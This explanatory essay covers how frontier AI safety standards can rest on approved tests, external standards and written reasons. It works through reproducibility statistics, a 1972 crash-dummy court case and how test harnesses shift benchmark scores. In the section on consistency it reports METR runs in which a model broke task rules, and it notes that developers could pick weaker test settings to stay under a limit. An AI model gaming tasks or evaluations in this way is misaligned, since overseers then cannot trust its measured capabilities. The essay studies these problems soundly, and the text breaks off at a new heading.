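# Grounding frontier AI safety standards in approved tests and recognised external standards

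## What a safety standard for frontier AI contains and what it can rest on

A safety standard for frontier AI is a written set of requirements for keeping severe risks from very capable AI models acceptably low. Each requirement specifies what the developer must do or what limit the model must stay within. A requirement can rest on a test that independent parties accept, a technical standard from an outside body, and a written reason for having it.

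Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day and the systems that developers build on them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, without setting a fixed amount of training computation. Its definition includes agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

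The word "standard" has a narrow and a loose sense. The joint drafting rules of ISO and IEC, two large international standards bodies, define a standard as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage uses the word more loosely for a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable systems. He points out that people can agree on such an account without a technical standard, because some matters are too hard to state precisely, and that few people read some technical standards. Below, "safety standard" has the loose sense. "External standard" has the narrow sense and means a technical standard from a body other than the regulator or the developer, such as ISO, IEC, the European bodies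 CEN and CENELEC, or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Laws, benchmarks and company frameworks

A standard is not binding by itself. Under the ISO/IEC rules, an obligation to follow one can come from, for example, legislation or a contract that refers to it. Recognition is the legal act or clause that gives an external standard this force or makes it count as evidence. In the European Union, recognition can bring a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who follows an officially cited standard is treated as meeting the matching legal requirement.

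Laws on frontier AI mostly stop short of technical detail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state bills, codes and voluntary commitments as they stood in June 2026. All nine contain the same four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. These duties don't specify how much hacking capability is too much. The EU AI Act words its duties for the most powerful models so broadly that a separate, voluntary Code of Practice has to supply the measures.

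A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score of 60% is neither safe nor unsafe until someone sets a threshold and attaches a consequence to it. There is also no settled way to run benchmarks yet. NIST sought comments on a draft guide to running them until the end of March 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

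The document most similar to a safety standard is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form, in which the developer commits to certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability. By 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced plans for similar ones. Carnegie saw the frameworks partly as prototypes for regulation. They differ from a standard in that one company writes, interprets and can change each framework.

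That difference shows in the wording of OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm once a system reaches its "High" capability level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded such documents, called for more detail on that phrase and found no quantitative threshold for the security controls. An ISO or IEC committee could not have published the clause, because their drafting rules allow only requirements that can be verified objectively. The rules ban "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength" as subjective.

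### Two proposals from 2023

Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made standard-setting the first of three building blocks for regulating frontier models. The others were registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and ways to secure compliance, from voluntary certification to licences. They expected developers to pilot safety practices, the better of which would become best practice and then national and international standards. Governments could eventually make those standards compulsory.

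They initially proposed that developers assess risks with the help of tests for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine the model, follow a standard protocol that ties release to assessed risk, and monitor the model after release. They also acknowledged that no robust, comprehensive set of evaluation methods existed to put such standards into operation, and that premature government action risked locking in immature rules.

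*Safety standards*, a forum post from the same year, defines a standard more mechanically, as a policy that combines a triggering condition, based on the properties of a particular AI system, with obligations that apply once the system meets that condition. In the post's example, the condition is autonomous replication, meaning that a system can host copies of itself and earn the money to pay for them. If a system can do this, its developer must spend at least 5% of the training cost on security audits over one month before deploying it.

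The post lists a wide range of obligations. Some limit use, for example by capping the number of users or requiring human approval once an agent's purchases pass $10 in an hour. Others make the developer wait until outside testers have spent a set sum looking for hazards and found none, or until a regulator accepts the developer's "safety argument". This resembles an engineering safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

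### The parts of a requirement

A requirement is one clause of a standard that a developer must meet. The two-part scheme of trigger and obligation is a good start, but it packs the measuring and the justifying into the trigger, where they are easy to overlook. Five parts are easier to work with. Take this requirement, which is invented for illustration and which no government or company has adopted:

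> A developer may not release a model that completes more than 60% of the tasks in a cyber test suite until named safeguards are in place.

| Part | What it settles | In the invented cyber requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which fact about a model brings the duty into play | Skill at cyber tasks, in a model that is due for release |
| Threshold | The level at which the duty begins | More than 60% of the tasks |
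| Test | How anyone finds out the level | The cyber test suite |
| Duty | What the developer must do or refrain from | Hold back the release until the named safeguards are in place |
| Reason | Why the rule exists and why the line sits there | Absent |

The last row is no slip. The sentence reads as complete without a reason, and a committee could adopt it in that form.

The trigger here is a capability that someone has to measure, but lawmakers have often preferred a proxy, chiefly the amount of computation used in training. California's S.B. 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *California Moves To Regulate Frontier AI With A Focus On Catastrophic Risk* (2025), while the EU's heavier duties begin at 10²⁵. The choice of threshold matters a good deal. Using estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold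 and around fifteen more between the two. Computation is easier to measure than hacking skill, but it is only loosely tied to danger. Governor Gavin Newsom made that objection when he vetoed an earlier Californian bill in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The EU has given its AI Office the power to designate models below its threshold. *Safety standards* also mentions a case where a proxy may work better than a direct test. Once a model is on sale, a whole industry may try to draw biotechnology skills out of it. No laboratory could match that effort beforehand, so a trend line from earlier models might predict the result more accurately.

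The invented requirement is hard to apply mainly because "completes" is ambiguous. A model's score depends on the harness, which is the software around the model during a test (prompts, tools, memory, limits on time and budget), and on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to get the model's best performance. Suppose a model completes 50% of the tasks with a plain prompt and 70% with better tools and a day per task. The requirement does not specify which figure counts. *Safety standards* offers a usable definition of a capability as anything the system does, or could be made to do by an actor with a stated budget and unrestricted access. Under that definition, a content filter does not lower the score if the actor could remove it within the budget, so a developer could not get under 60% merely by making the model refuse. Measurement error is a smaller problem, since a model that scores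 61% on one run may score 58% on the next.

The duty also needs its own check, because "named safeguards" can be as vague as "sufficiently minimize". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that a standard for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft specify encryption, access controls and network segmentation with measurable properties, instead of telling developers to "adequately protect" the weights. The invented requirement would likewise have to name each safeguard and specify how well it must work.

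### What tests, outside standards and written reasons add

An approved test is a test method that an authority or standards body has accepted as a way to show that a developer meets a requirement. Without one, nobody can check compliance. If the developer runs the cyber suite its own way and reports 55%, and an outside group runs it differently and gets 65%, there is no agreed basis for deciding whether the release broke the rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the US government to set binding standards for developers' frameworks, calls unchecked standards "meaningless". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a related fault in a governance blueprint from OpenAI, saying that it lists obligations that really form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The paper counts evaluations for severe risks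 among the most important of these obligations.

*Safety standards* suggests that a national regulator could do without a formal test and instead use its judgement to weigh whatever evidence outside experts bring. It expects exact capability tests to matter mostly for companies that regulate themselves and for agreements between countries, and it puts more weight on competent red teams, people whose job is to attack a system and find its faults. This would work for a regulator with expert staff and legal authority. The drawback is that a developer could not know before the ruling whether its model had crossed the line.

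With an external standard, each developer doesn't have to invent its own way of showing that it meets a requirement. In the cyber case, the standard might fix how to build the task suite, how many runs to make, what tools the model gets and what the report must contain, and the requirement could then cite it briefly. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an essay on a personal website, describes how developers' frameworks differ without such a standard. Meta's framework calls for protections only when a model has all the capabilities that a threat scenario needs, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act when it has only some of them. Two similar models could therefore get different treatment depending on who built them. Carmakers share a safety standard, ISO 26262, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) identifies the lack of comparable standards in frontier AI as a significant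 area for future research.

A documented justification is a written record of why a requirement exists, why its threshold sits where it does and what evidence supports it. The committee needs this record when circumstances change, because the wording of the requirement does not explain the threshold. Suppose that a year after adoption, every new model completes 90% of the cyber suite. If the 60% threshold marked the point at which a novice could break into a hospital network, it should stay and the safeguards should apply to every new model. If it was set just above the best score at the time, it has lost its meaning and the committee needs a new test.

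ISO and IEC permit explanations for individual characteristics in a standard but do not generally require them. Leaving them out may do little harm when products change slowly, but it is a bigger problem for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, notes that capabilities shift significantly every few months. Requirements must then either be specific and revised at the same pace, or stay abstract, with phrases like "best practices" that give users and auditors little guidance. Written reasons make fast revision safer because whoever changes a requirement can see what it was meant to protect. *AI Security Priorities* accordingly recommends regular review and guidance on which requirements apply in which contexts and why. California law requires one such review. Each year a state department must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model in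 light of technical developments, scientific literature and accepted standards.

### Requirements on results and on process

A standard can place requirements on results, which are limits the model must meet, or on process, which are steps the developer must take. The ISO/IEC drafting rules draw a related contrast between design and performance requirements, using a piece of furniture, a table, as an example. A design requirement would specify four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would specify tests of stability and strength that the table must withstand. The rules give preference to performance requirements wherever possible because these leave makers free to find better designs, and they usually favour tests on the finished product over requirements on the manufacturing process.

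The rules allow exceptions, though, because performance tests can become complicated, slow and expensive, and because inspectors have to examine how some products, such as pressure vessels, are manufactured. They also forbid standards from specifying a product's reliability when no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. Frontier models seem more like pressure vessels than tables.

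The invented cyber requirement mixes the two kinds, because its threshold is a result and its duty concerns what the developer does before release. A pure requirement on results might limit the model to completing at most 5% of the tasks with its safeguards running. A pure process requirement might oblige the developer to commission an outside cyber evaluation and publish a summary, whatever the score.

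Most existing rules for frontier AI are process rules, including the four common duties in the CSIS comparison and nearly all of the 2023 list from Anderljung and colleagues. In October 2026, three US agencies added ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent breaks its operator's rules without being told to during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. An inspector can check duties like these from records and interviews, without a trusted measure of what the model can do, but a developer can complete every step and still release a dangerous model.

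### Who writes standards

In some industries the regulator tests products and sets the standards. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of US car safety, where government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and prescribe national standards. The same report describes an AI industry that largely polices itself. The government's testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), had about $10 million a year and no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, is among those proposing a stronger public role. Under its tiered scheme, national or international bodies would enforce hard requirements before developers train or deploy a system.

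Standards bodies work by consensus, which gives their documents authority but makes them slow to produce. For subjects still under technical development, ISO and IEC have a lesser document, the Technical Specification, which may contain requirements before agreement on a full international standard is possible. Laboratories can write faster and know their own models best, but they would be setting the limits on their own products. Private consortia fall between standards bodies and laboratories. One is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has been drawing up best practices. Brundage suggests that standards might evolve well there because it is close to daily work.

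The EU Code of Practice fits none of these types neatly. A law called for it, independent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio chaired its working groups, companies lobbied over the text, and signing it is voluntary. CSIS records a heated dispute over whether outside evaluators should test the models. The final text requires outside evaluation but exempts a company if its model is similar enough to one already considered safe, or if the company cannot find qualified experts.

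## What makes a test good enough to write into a standard

A regulator can enforce the invented 60% cyber limit fairly only if a second laboratory testing the same model would normally reach the same verdict. Chemistry, engineering and car safety dealt with this problem long before AI, and the requirements for putting a test into a rule are much the same in all three. The test must measure a defined quantity by a written procedure. It must be known how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats the test (repeatability) and when different laboratories run it (reproducibility). There must also be evidence that the test measures the property the rule is about (validity). Finally, the rule needs competent laboratories and a decision rule, set in advance, for handling results close to the limit.

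AI testing is far from this. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a list of research priorities that followed a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, concluded that current measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It added that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. For the cyber limit, the necessary margin can be calculated.

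### The quantity and the procedure

The word "completes" in the invented requirement still needs a definition. Besides naming a harness, the standard has to specify whether a task counts only if the model succeeds on the first attempt, or also if it succeeds once in ten attempts. Alternatively, it could follow the budget-based definition in *Safety standards* and use the highest score that any competent team could get from the model for $50,000.

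The $50,000 version is closest to what an attacker could achieve, but it changes what it means when laboratories get different results. If five laboratories weigh the same steel bar and get different answers, the differences are errors, and the average is probably better than any single result. But when teams each try to get the most out of a model, the highest score obtained honestly shows what the model can do. The lower scores may only show that the other teams had worse tools, so an average would understate the danger.

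A standard can avoid this problem by fixing the prompts, tools, time and budget, and defining the measured quantity as the score under those conditions. The test then measures something narrower than what a determined attacker might achieve. The calculations below assume a fixed procedure of this kind.

The main international standard on agreement between laboratories' results is ISO 5725, and ASTM E691 is an American counterpart. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021) reproduces the 2019 edition of ISO's basic method without changes. Its instructions are for physical samples, but several carry over to AI. The same operator must do each group of repeat tests within a short time, on the same equipment, and treat every repeat as a test of new material. A tester who rewrites the prompt after seeing the first score breaks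 the last condition. The standard defines a "laboratory" as a combination of operator, equipment and site, so one company with two independent teams, each with its own set-up, could count as two.

Samples must also stay identical until the laboratories test them, which for food or blood may mean shipping them frozen. If a developer updated its model during the trial, laboratories could end up testing different versions. The developer would have to keep one version available, unchanged, until the last laboratory had finished.

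### How closely laboratories agree

In the basic ISO trial, organisers send the same material to several laboratories, and each laboratory tests it the same number of times. The standard treats every result *y* as a sum of three parts:

> y = m + B + e

Here *m* is the general average, *B* is the amount by which one laboratory consistently runs high or low, and *e* is the random error in each measurement. The spread of *e* gives the repeatability variance, and the spread of *B* gives the between-laboratory variance. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation.) Adding them gives the reproducibility variance:

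> reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance

Suppose five laboratories each run the cyber suite four times on the same model. Their average scores are 48, 52, 55, 59 and 61%, and the scores within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 points. These numbers are invented.

The overall average is 55%. The laboratory averages differ from it by −7, −3, 0, 4 and 6 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 110. Dividing by four, one fewer than the number of laboratories, gives a variance of 27.5 for the laboratory averages. Noise between runs contributes 2²/4 = 1 to that variance, because each average comes from four runs. Subtracting it leaves a between-laboratory variance of 26.5. Adding the repeatability variance, 2² = 4, gives a reproducibility variance of 30.5, so the reproducibility standard deviation is about 5.5 points.

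Two single results from different laboratories can therefore differ by about 15 points by chance (1.96 × √2 × 5.5, at the usual 95% level), compared with 5 to 6 points for two results from the same laboratory. A developer could get 52% and a regulator 66% on the same model without either making a mistake. The developer would probably be surprised, because its own repeats would have differed by only a few points. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from differences between laboratories, which a laboratory can't detect from its own results alone.

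The laboratory that got 48% stays in the results because it passes Grubbs' test, ISO's check for outliers. The test divides the laboratory's distance from the overall average by the standard deviation of the laboratory averages. Here that gives about 1.3, and with five laboratories ISO flags a result only above 1.715. The panel in charge of a trial also has to consider whether defects in the written method caused results to disagree. For an AI test that seems the first place to look, since a vague instruction about which tools the model may use could easily produce a gap of this size.

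The newer edition of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) limits the basic method to roughly normally distributed results on a continuous scale. A percentage score over a few hundred tasks is close enough, but a pass or fail on a single task would not be. The basic method also requires a procedure that is already standardised and in regular use in several laboratories. A new AI test would not meet that condition, but ISO allows the same approach for a preliminary estimate.

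### A decision rule for the 60% limit

Under the simplest decision rule, a model passes if its measured score is below the 60% limit. Its true score is the average that a very large number of laboratories would get by following the procedure. A model with a true score of exactly 60% has an even chance of passing, and one with a true score of 65% passes about 18% of the time.

A regulator that wants 95% confidence has to leave a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 9 points, on either side of the limit. One laboratory's result must therefore be below about 51% to show with that confidence that the model is under the limit, or above about 69% to show that it is over. A single result between those figures is inconclusive.

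Statistics can't settle whether a model that scores in that range should pass. The working limit is 51% if the developer has to prove that its model is under the official limit, and 69% if the regulator has to prove a breach. The invented requirement doesn't specify who has the burden of proof, and that choice matters more than moving the official threshold by five points would. Putting the burden on the developer would fail some models that are under the official limit, since a model with a true score of 50% would score above the 51% working limit about four times in ten.

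More testing can narrow the gap, depending on the kind of testing. The last column below gives the result needed for 95% confidence that the model is under 60%, assuming the standard deviations from the invented trial are correct.

| Evidence | Standard deviation (points) | Result must be below |
|---|---|---|
| One run in one laboratory | 5.5 | 50.9% |
| Average of four runs in one laboratory | 5.2 | 51.4% |
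| Average of unlimited runs in one laboratory | 5.1 | 51.5% |
| One run, after a tighter procedure halves the differences between laboratories | 3.3 | 54.6% |
| Average of five laboratories with four runs each | 2.3 | 56.1% |

Repeating the test in one laboratory achieves almost nothing, even with unlimited runs. Using more laboratories helps a good deal, and so does improving the written procedure. Improving the procedure is probably cheaper, because the work only has to be done once.

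The decision rule also has to specify which results count. Suppose a model's true score is exactly 60%, and a test by one laboratory has a 5% chance of scoring it below the 51% mark. If the developer hires five laboratories and submits only the lowest score, the chance that the submitted score falls below the mark rises to about 23%. The rule should therefore name the laboratory in advance or require the developer to submit every result.

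### What five laboratories cannot establish

The 5.5 points are a rough estimate. By ISO's planning figures, an estimate from five laboratories with four runs each may miss the true value by roughly 57% to 67%, depending on how much larger the reproducibility standard deviation is than the repeatability standard deviation. If the true figure were 5.5 points, another trial of the same size could produce an estimate anywhere from about 2 to about 9. More runs per laboratory would hardly reduce the error, while forty laboratories would bring it down to around 20%. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, these numbers are for planning a trial and should not serve as confidence limits afterwards.

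The usual statistical correction for such a small trial (Student's *t*) lowers the mark for a single result from 51% to about 49%, and the mark for the five-laboratory average from 56.1% to 55.0%. The model's average over twenty runs in the five laboratories was 55%, exactly at the corrected mark.

The trial also covers only one model at one level of skill. ISO's design normally uses materials at several levels because precision often changes with the level, and the results apply only within the range tested. Five laboratories that agree reasonably well on a model scoring 55% may disagree much more about next year's model, particularly if it works for hours on each task and has more chances to make mistakes.

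Agreement between laboratories also doesn't show that their average is right. ISO separates precision, which is how closely results agree, from trueness, which is how close the average of many results comes to a true or accepted reference value. Hacking ability has no accepted reference value of the kind that exists for mass. If all five laboratories used the same poor harness, they might agree to within a point on a score that is 20 points too low.

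The choice of tasks introduces a separate error if the requirement is meant to cover hacking in general, as the committee presumably intends, rather than only the tasks in the suite. Suppose the suite has 200 tasks, which are a sample of all those the committee could have chosen. For a model near the limit, the standard error from sampling is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The trial can't reveal this error because every laboratory used the same tasks.

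The 3.5 points already include the ordinary variation between runs, so they replace the repeatability part of the sum. The total standard deviation rises to about 6.2 points, and the mark for a single result falls only slightly, from 51% to about 50%. This calculation assumes 200 unrelated tasks. If 40 of them depend on the same trick, the suite provides less information than its size suggests and the error is larger. Quadrupling the suite to 800 unrelated tasks would halve the sampling error but would not reduce the differences between laboratories.

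### Validity and competent laboratories

Under the OECD's guidance on validating test methods for chemical hazards, scientists assess whether a method is reliable and relevant for a defined purpose. They measure reliability through trials between laboratories. To check relevance, they try the method on reference chemicals whose hazards they already know from other evidence, and see whether it sorts them correctly. They also state which kinds of chemical the method covers.

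AI has few equivalents of a reference chemical. A committee could check the low end of the scale with an old model that nobody considers dangerous, but to check the high end it would need a model that has demonstrably helped novices break into hospital networks, and such models are rare. Evidence that a test is relevant must therefore come from less direct sources, such as experiments with human participants.

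Song and colleagues divide validity into three parts, and existing AI benchmarks and audits are often weak on all of them. Internal validity is whether the score reflects real ability or some quirk of the test. A model that has memorised published solutions to the cyber tasks would score well for the wrong reason. External validity is whether the result holds outside the test, for example against a network with defenders watching it. Construct validity is whether the tasks measure the property they are meant to measure, which isn't obvious for abstract properties such as deception.

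Even a sound method needs people who can carry it out. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, covers staff competence, equipment, records and impartiality. Laboratories are expected to check their work against that of others, and must document their decision rule if they declare a pass or a fail. Accreditation shows that a laboratory can run a method properly, but it is little evidence that a regulator chose the right method. The same would be true of any licence for AI assessors.

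### A crash-test dummy in court

A US court once ruled on a safety standard whose test was not ready. In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) amended its Standard 208 to require protection that works without any action by the occupants, which in practice meant airbags. Carmakers had to show that the forces on an instrumented dummy stayed within set limits in crashes, including one into a barrier at 30 miles per hour. For the dummy, NHTSA relied on an external standard, Recommended Practice J963 from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). Chrysler, Ford and other companies challenged the amended standard in court.

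Under the governing statute, a safety standard had to be workable, meet a real need for safer vehicles and be "stated in objective terms". In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with NHTSA on the first two requirements, holding that the agency could even demand technology that carmakers had not finished developing. But it sided with the carmakers on objectivity. It took "objective" to mean that a test can produce identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions, and that compliance depends on instrument readings rather than people's opinions.

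J963's specifications for crash-test dummies were far too loose. Two dummies could both satisfy J963 and give different readings in the same car. It allowed a dummy's neck to be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which changed the forces on the head. The specifications for the chest and head were also too loose.

The engineers knew this. Minutes of the SAE's own subcommittee recorded that it had intended J963 as a research tool, and that until better specifications existed it could serve only as a guide. NHTSA kept J963 as the best specification available and promised improvements. The agency also promised not to fail a car that had passed the manufacturer's own properly conducted tests, as long as the difference in results came from the dummies. The court called this assurance "illusory", because NHTSA staff would have to judge whether it did.

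The court struck out only the paragraph that required the J963 dummy, and everything in Standard 208 that didn't depend on that dummy stayed in force. It told NHTSA to write objective specifications and to delay the airbag deadline until a reasonable time afterwards. The carmakers had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of human injury, but the court expressly declined to decide that. *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, a later appeals case, describes the 1972 court as finding that the dummies had failed to replicate several characteristics of the human body. That summary could mislead readers, because the court's ruling on the dummies concerned only whether they gave consistent readings.

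One of the three judges, William Miller, dissented on the dummy. He thought that "objective" needed to mean only "measurable", and that the statute treated a safety standard and the method of checking compliance as separate things. NHTSA could therefore set the limits first and have the industry help to develop the test. He warned that the majority was indefinitely postponing a device that promised to reduce deaths. He also noted that Standard 208 had a rollover test in which someone checked by eye whether any part of the dummy had left the car. Even that test would fail the majority's definition, because it didn't use a measuring instrument. Much AI testing would have the same difficulty, because experts often have to judge whether a model's answer would really help an attacker.

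He was right about the delay. In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit acknowledged that the earlier decision had indefinitely postponed every option open to carmakers after August 1973 except one, seat belts that stop the engine from starting until the front occupants buckle up. The amendment that introduced this option required the outer front belts to pass a test using the same faulty dummy. The court dropped that test but was able to keep the duty to install the belts because it held that an older, very detailed seat-belt standard applied instead.

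The reasoning in these cases is relevant to AI, even though they interpret one word in one American statute and don't bind AI regulators. The court was concerned that a company facing heavy penalties had no assurance that the agency's test would match its own. A developer under the 60% limit would be in the same position, because results can differ by 15 points.

NHTSA replaced the specifications in 1973. *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, by Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, describes the procedure that grew out of the ruling. Staff take several dummies apart and measure each piece against publicly available engineering drawings. They test dummies from different manufacturers for repeatability and reproducibility, and check that they respond like a human body. Laboratories usually also test the dummy's main components immediately before and after each official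 crash test to check that the dummy still works. For one instrumented leg, NHTSA accepted responses within 10% of the average from several samples.

An AI laboratory could borrow the before-and-after check by running a frozen reference model through the harness at the start and end of each evaluation. It would discard the evaluation if the reference score had moved outside an agreed range. This would catch a broken tool or a changed software library, which might otherwise look like a change in the model under test.

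### Reproducibility when the output varies

Defining reproducibility as identical results would rule out most tests of language models, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently on each run. Laboratories can suppress much of this variation by fixing the random seeds (the starting numbers for the model's random choices), the hardware and the software versions, but people don't use models under those conditions. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), a white paper on the standards behind the EU AI Act, therefore proposes defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation.

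Their protocol has two stages. A laboratory first takes a baseline with fixed seeds and versions. It then deliberately varies the conditions in ways that reflect real use and measures how much the result changes. Safety-relevant results would come with confidence intervals, and laboratories would report the variation they found across runs and hardware. Developers would declare which parts of the system are not deterministic, so that laboratories know what variation to expect.

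In the cyber suite, the baseline would mostly check that each laboratory has installed the tests correctly. If one laboratory gets 55% under fixed conditions and another gets 49%, one of them has probably set up the harness wrongly, and they would need to find the fault before going further. In the second stage, the laboratories might reword the prompts, change the hardware and replace one hacking tool with a similar one. If the score stays between 53% and 57%, the committee has a usable measurement. If it swings between 40% and 70%, the suite isn't ready for a pass-or-fail limit, whatever the average.

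Crash dummies, like AI tests, don't give identical readings every time, so NHTSA works with an accepted range, and ISO 5725 exists because laboratories don't always agree. The larger difference with AI is that some of the variation comes from the product itself. A dummy's loose neck is a fault in the instrument, but a model that breaks into a network on one attempt in ten really does behave that way. An attacker with ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of getting in at least once, yet a perfectly stable average of 10% would make this model seem fairly harmless. The standard has to specify which property must be stable, and for dangerous skills the chance of at least one success over many attempts may matter more than the average success rate.

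Bisconti and Galisai offer a definition and a method, but no trial showing that laboratories could follow them. They also don't say how much variation is acceptable. In their scheme, general AI standards would supply the tests and separate standards for each sector would set the limits, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. This division works less well for frontier models, which are sold to every sector at once, so someone would still have to set a limit for the model itself.

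An outside laboratory can't fix the seeds and software versions of a model that runs only on its developer's computers. The white paper suggests that standards could require developers to supply a ready-made test environment in which third parties can rerun the evaluation. This would remove many accidental differences between laboratories, but leave the developer in charge of the environment used to test its own model.

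## Whether tests of AI models give consistent results

Tests of AI models often give inconsistent results. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test on the same day. That gap is much larger than the 15 points by which the invented laboratories in the cyber example could differ by chance. The largest disagreements on record come from testers' choices about software, scoring and questions, and random variation between runs seems to matter less. Nobody appears to have run a full ISO-style trial on a frontier model, with several laboratories following one written method, so the evidence comes from published scores, audits of test questions and a few joint exercises by government institutes.

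### The software around the model

The test with the two scores was ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's flagship model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, and the model has to decide what to keep in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they fit in its working memory.

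| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous skills, but the table shows that whether a model passes a limit like the invented 60% one could depend on how the test is run. At high effort, Astra scores under 60% with one harness and almost perfectly with the other. With the Standard harness, the effort setting alone changes the score by 45 points. More effort does not always raise the score, since the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

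OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an investigation into the model's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

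OpenAI recommends that testers use the settings from its own products, because these match real use. ARC Prize argues that only the common interface allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and it now publishes both results with labels. Both positions seem reasonable, because the two setups measure different things. For a safety limit, the score with the developer's own settings is probably more relevant, since an attacker who buys access to the product gets those settings too. But while OpenAI had reason to look for settings that raised its score on an intelligence test, a developer would gain from keeping the weaker settings on a test of hacking skill that could block a release.

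The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government AI institutes with members from nine countries and the European Union. Its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers always to grade answers in the same way. Whether they should also produce the answers in the same way depends on their purpose. If they want to know the most that a model can do, a prompt that works badly for that model is of little use.

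Scores that don't name the harness used can mislead even people who follow the field. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread after Astra's launch, and TNW had printed it too. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

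### Runs in which the model breaks the rules

The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model broke the rules of the task in some runs, and METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways, each counting those runs differently.

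| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model and its runs are identical in all three rows. If a standard set a limit of 40 hours, the model would pass on the point estimate in the first row and fail on those in the other two. METR does not consider any of the numbers robust. Leaving the runs out is especially damaging because it removes all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

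A standard could reasonably use either of the other two treatments. Counting the runs as failures measures what the model can do within the rules, while counting them as successes measures whether it gets the result by any means. The second is closer to what worries people about an attacker, but it gives credit for a skill the model may not have used. The standard has to specify the treatment before the test, because a developer that knows the results will prefer the one that suits it.

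Even if testers agreed on how to count runs that broke the rules, their results could differ if they disagreed about which runs did so. METR's result depends on both how it detects such runs and how it counts them. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model breaks the rules, so a second laboratory using slightly different wording might get more or fewer such runs.

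### Faulty questions

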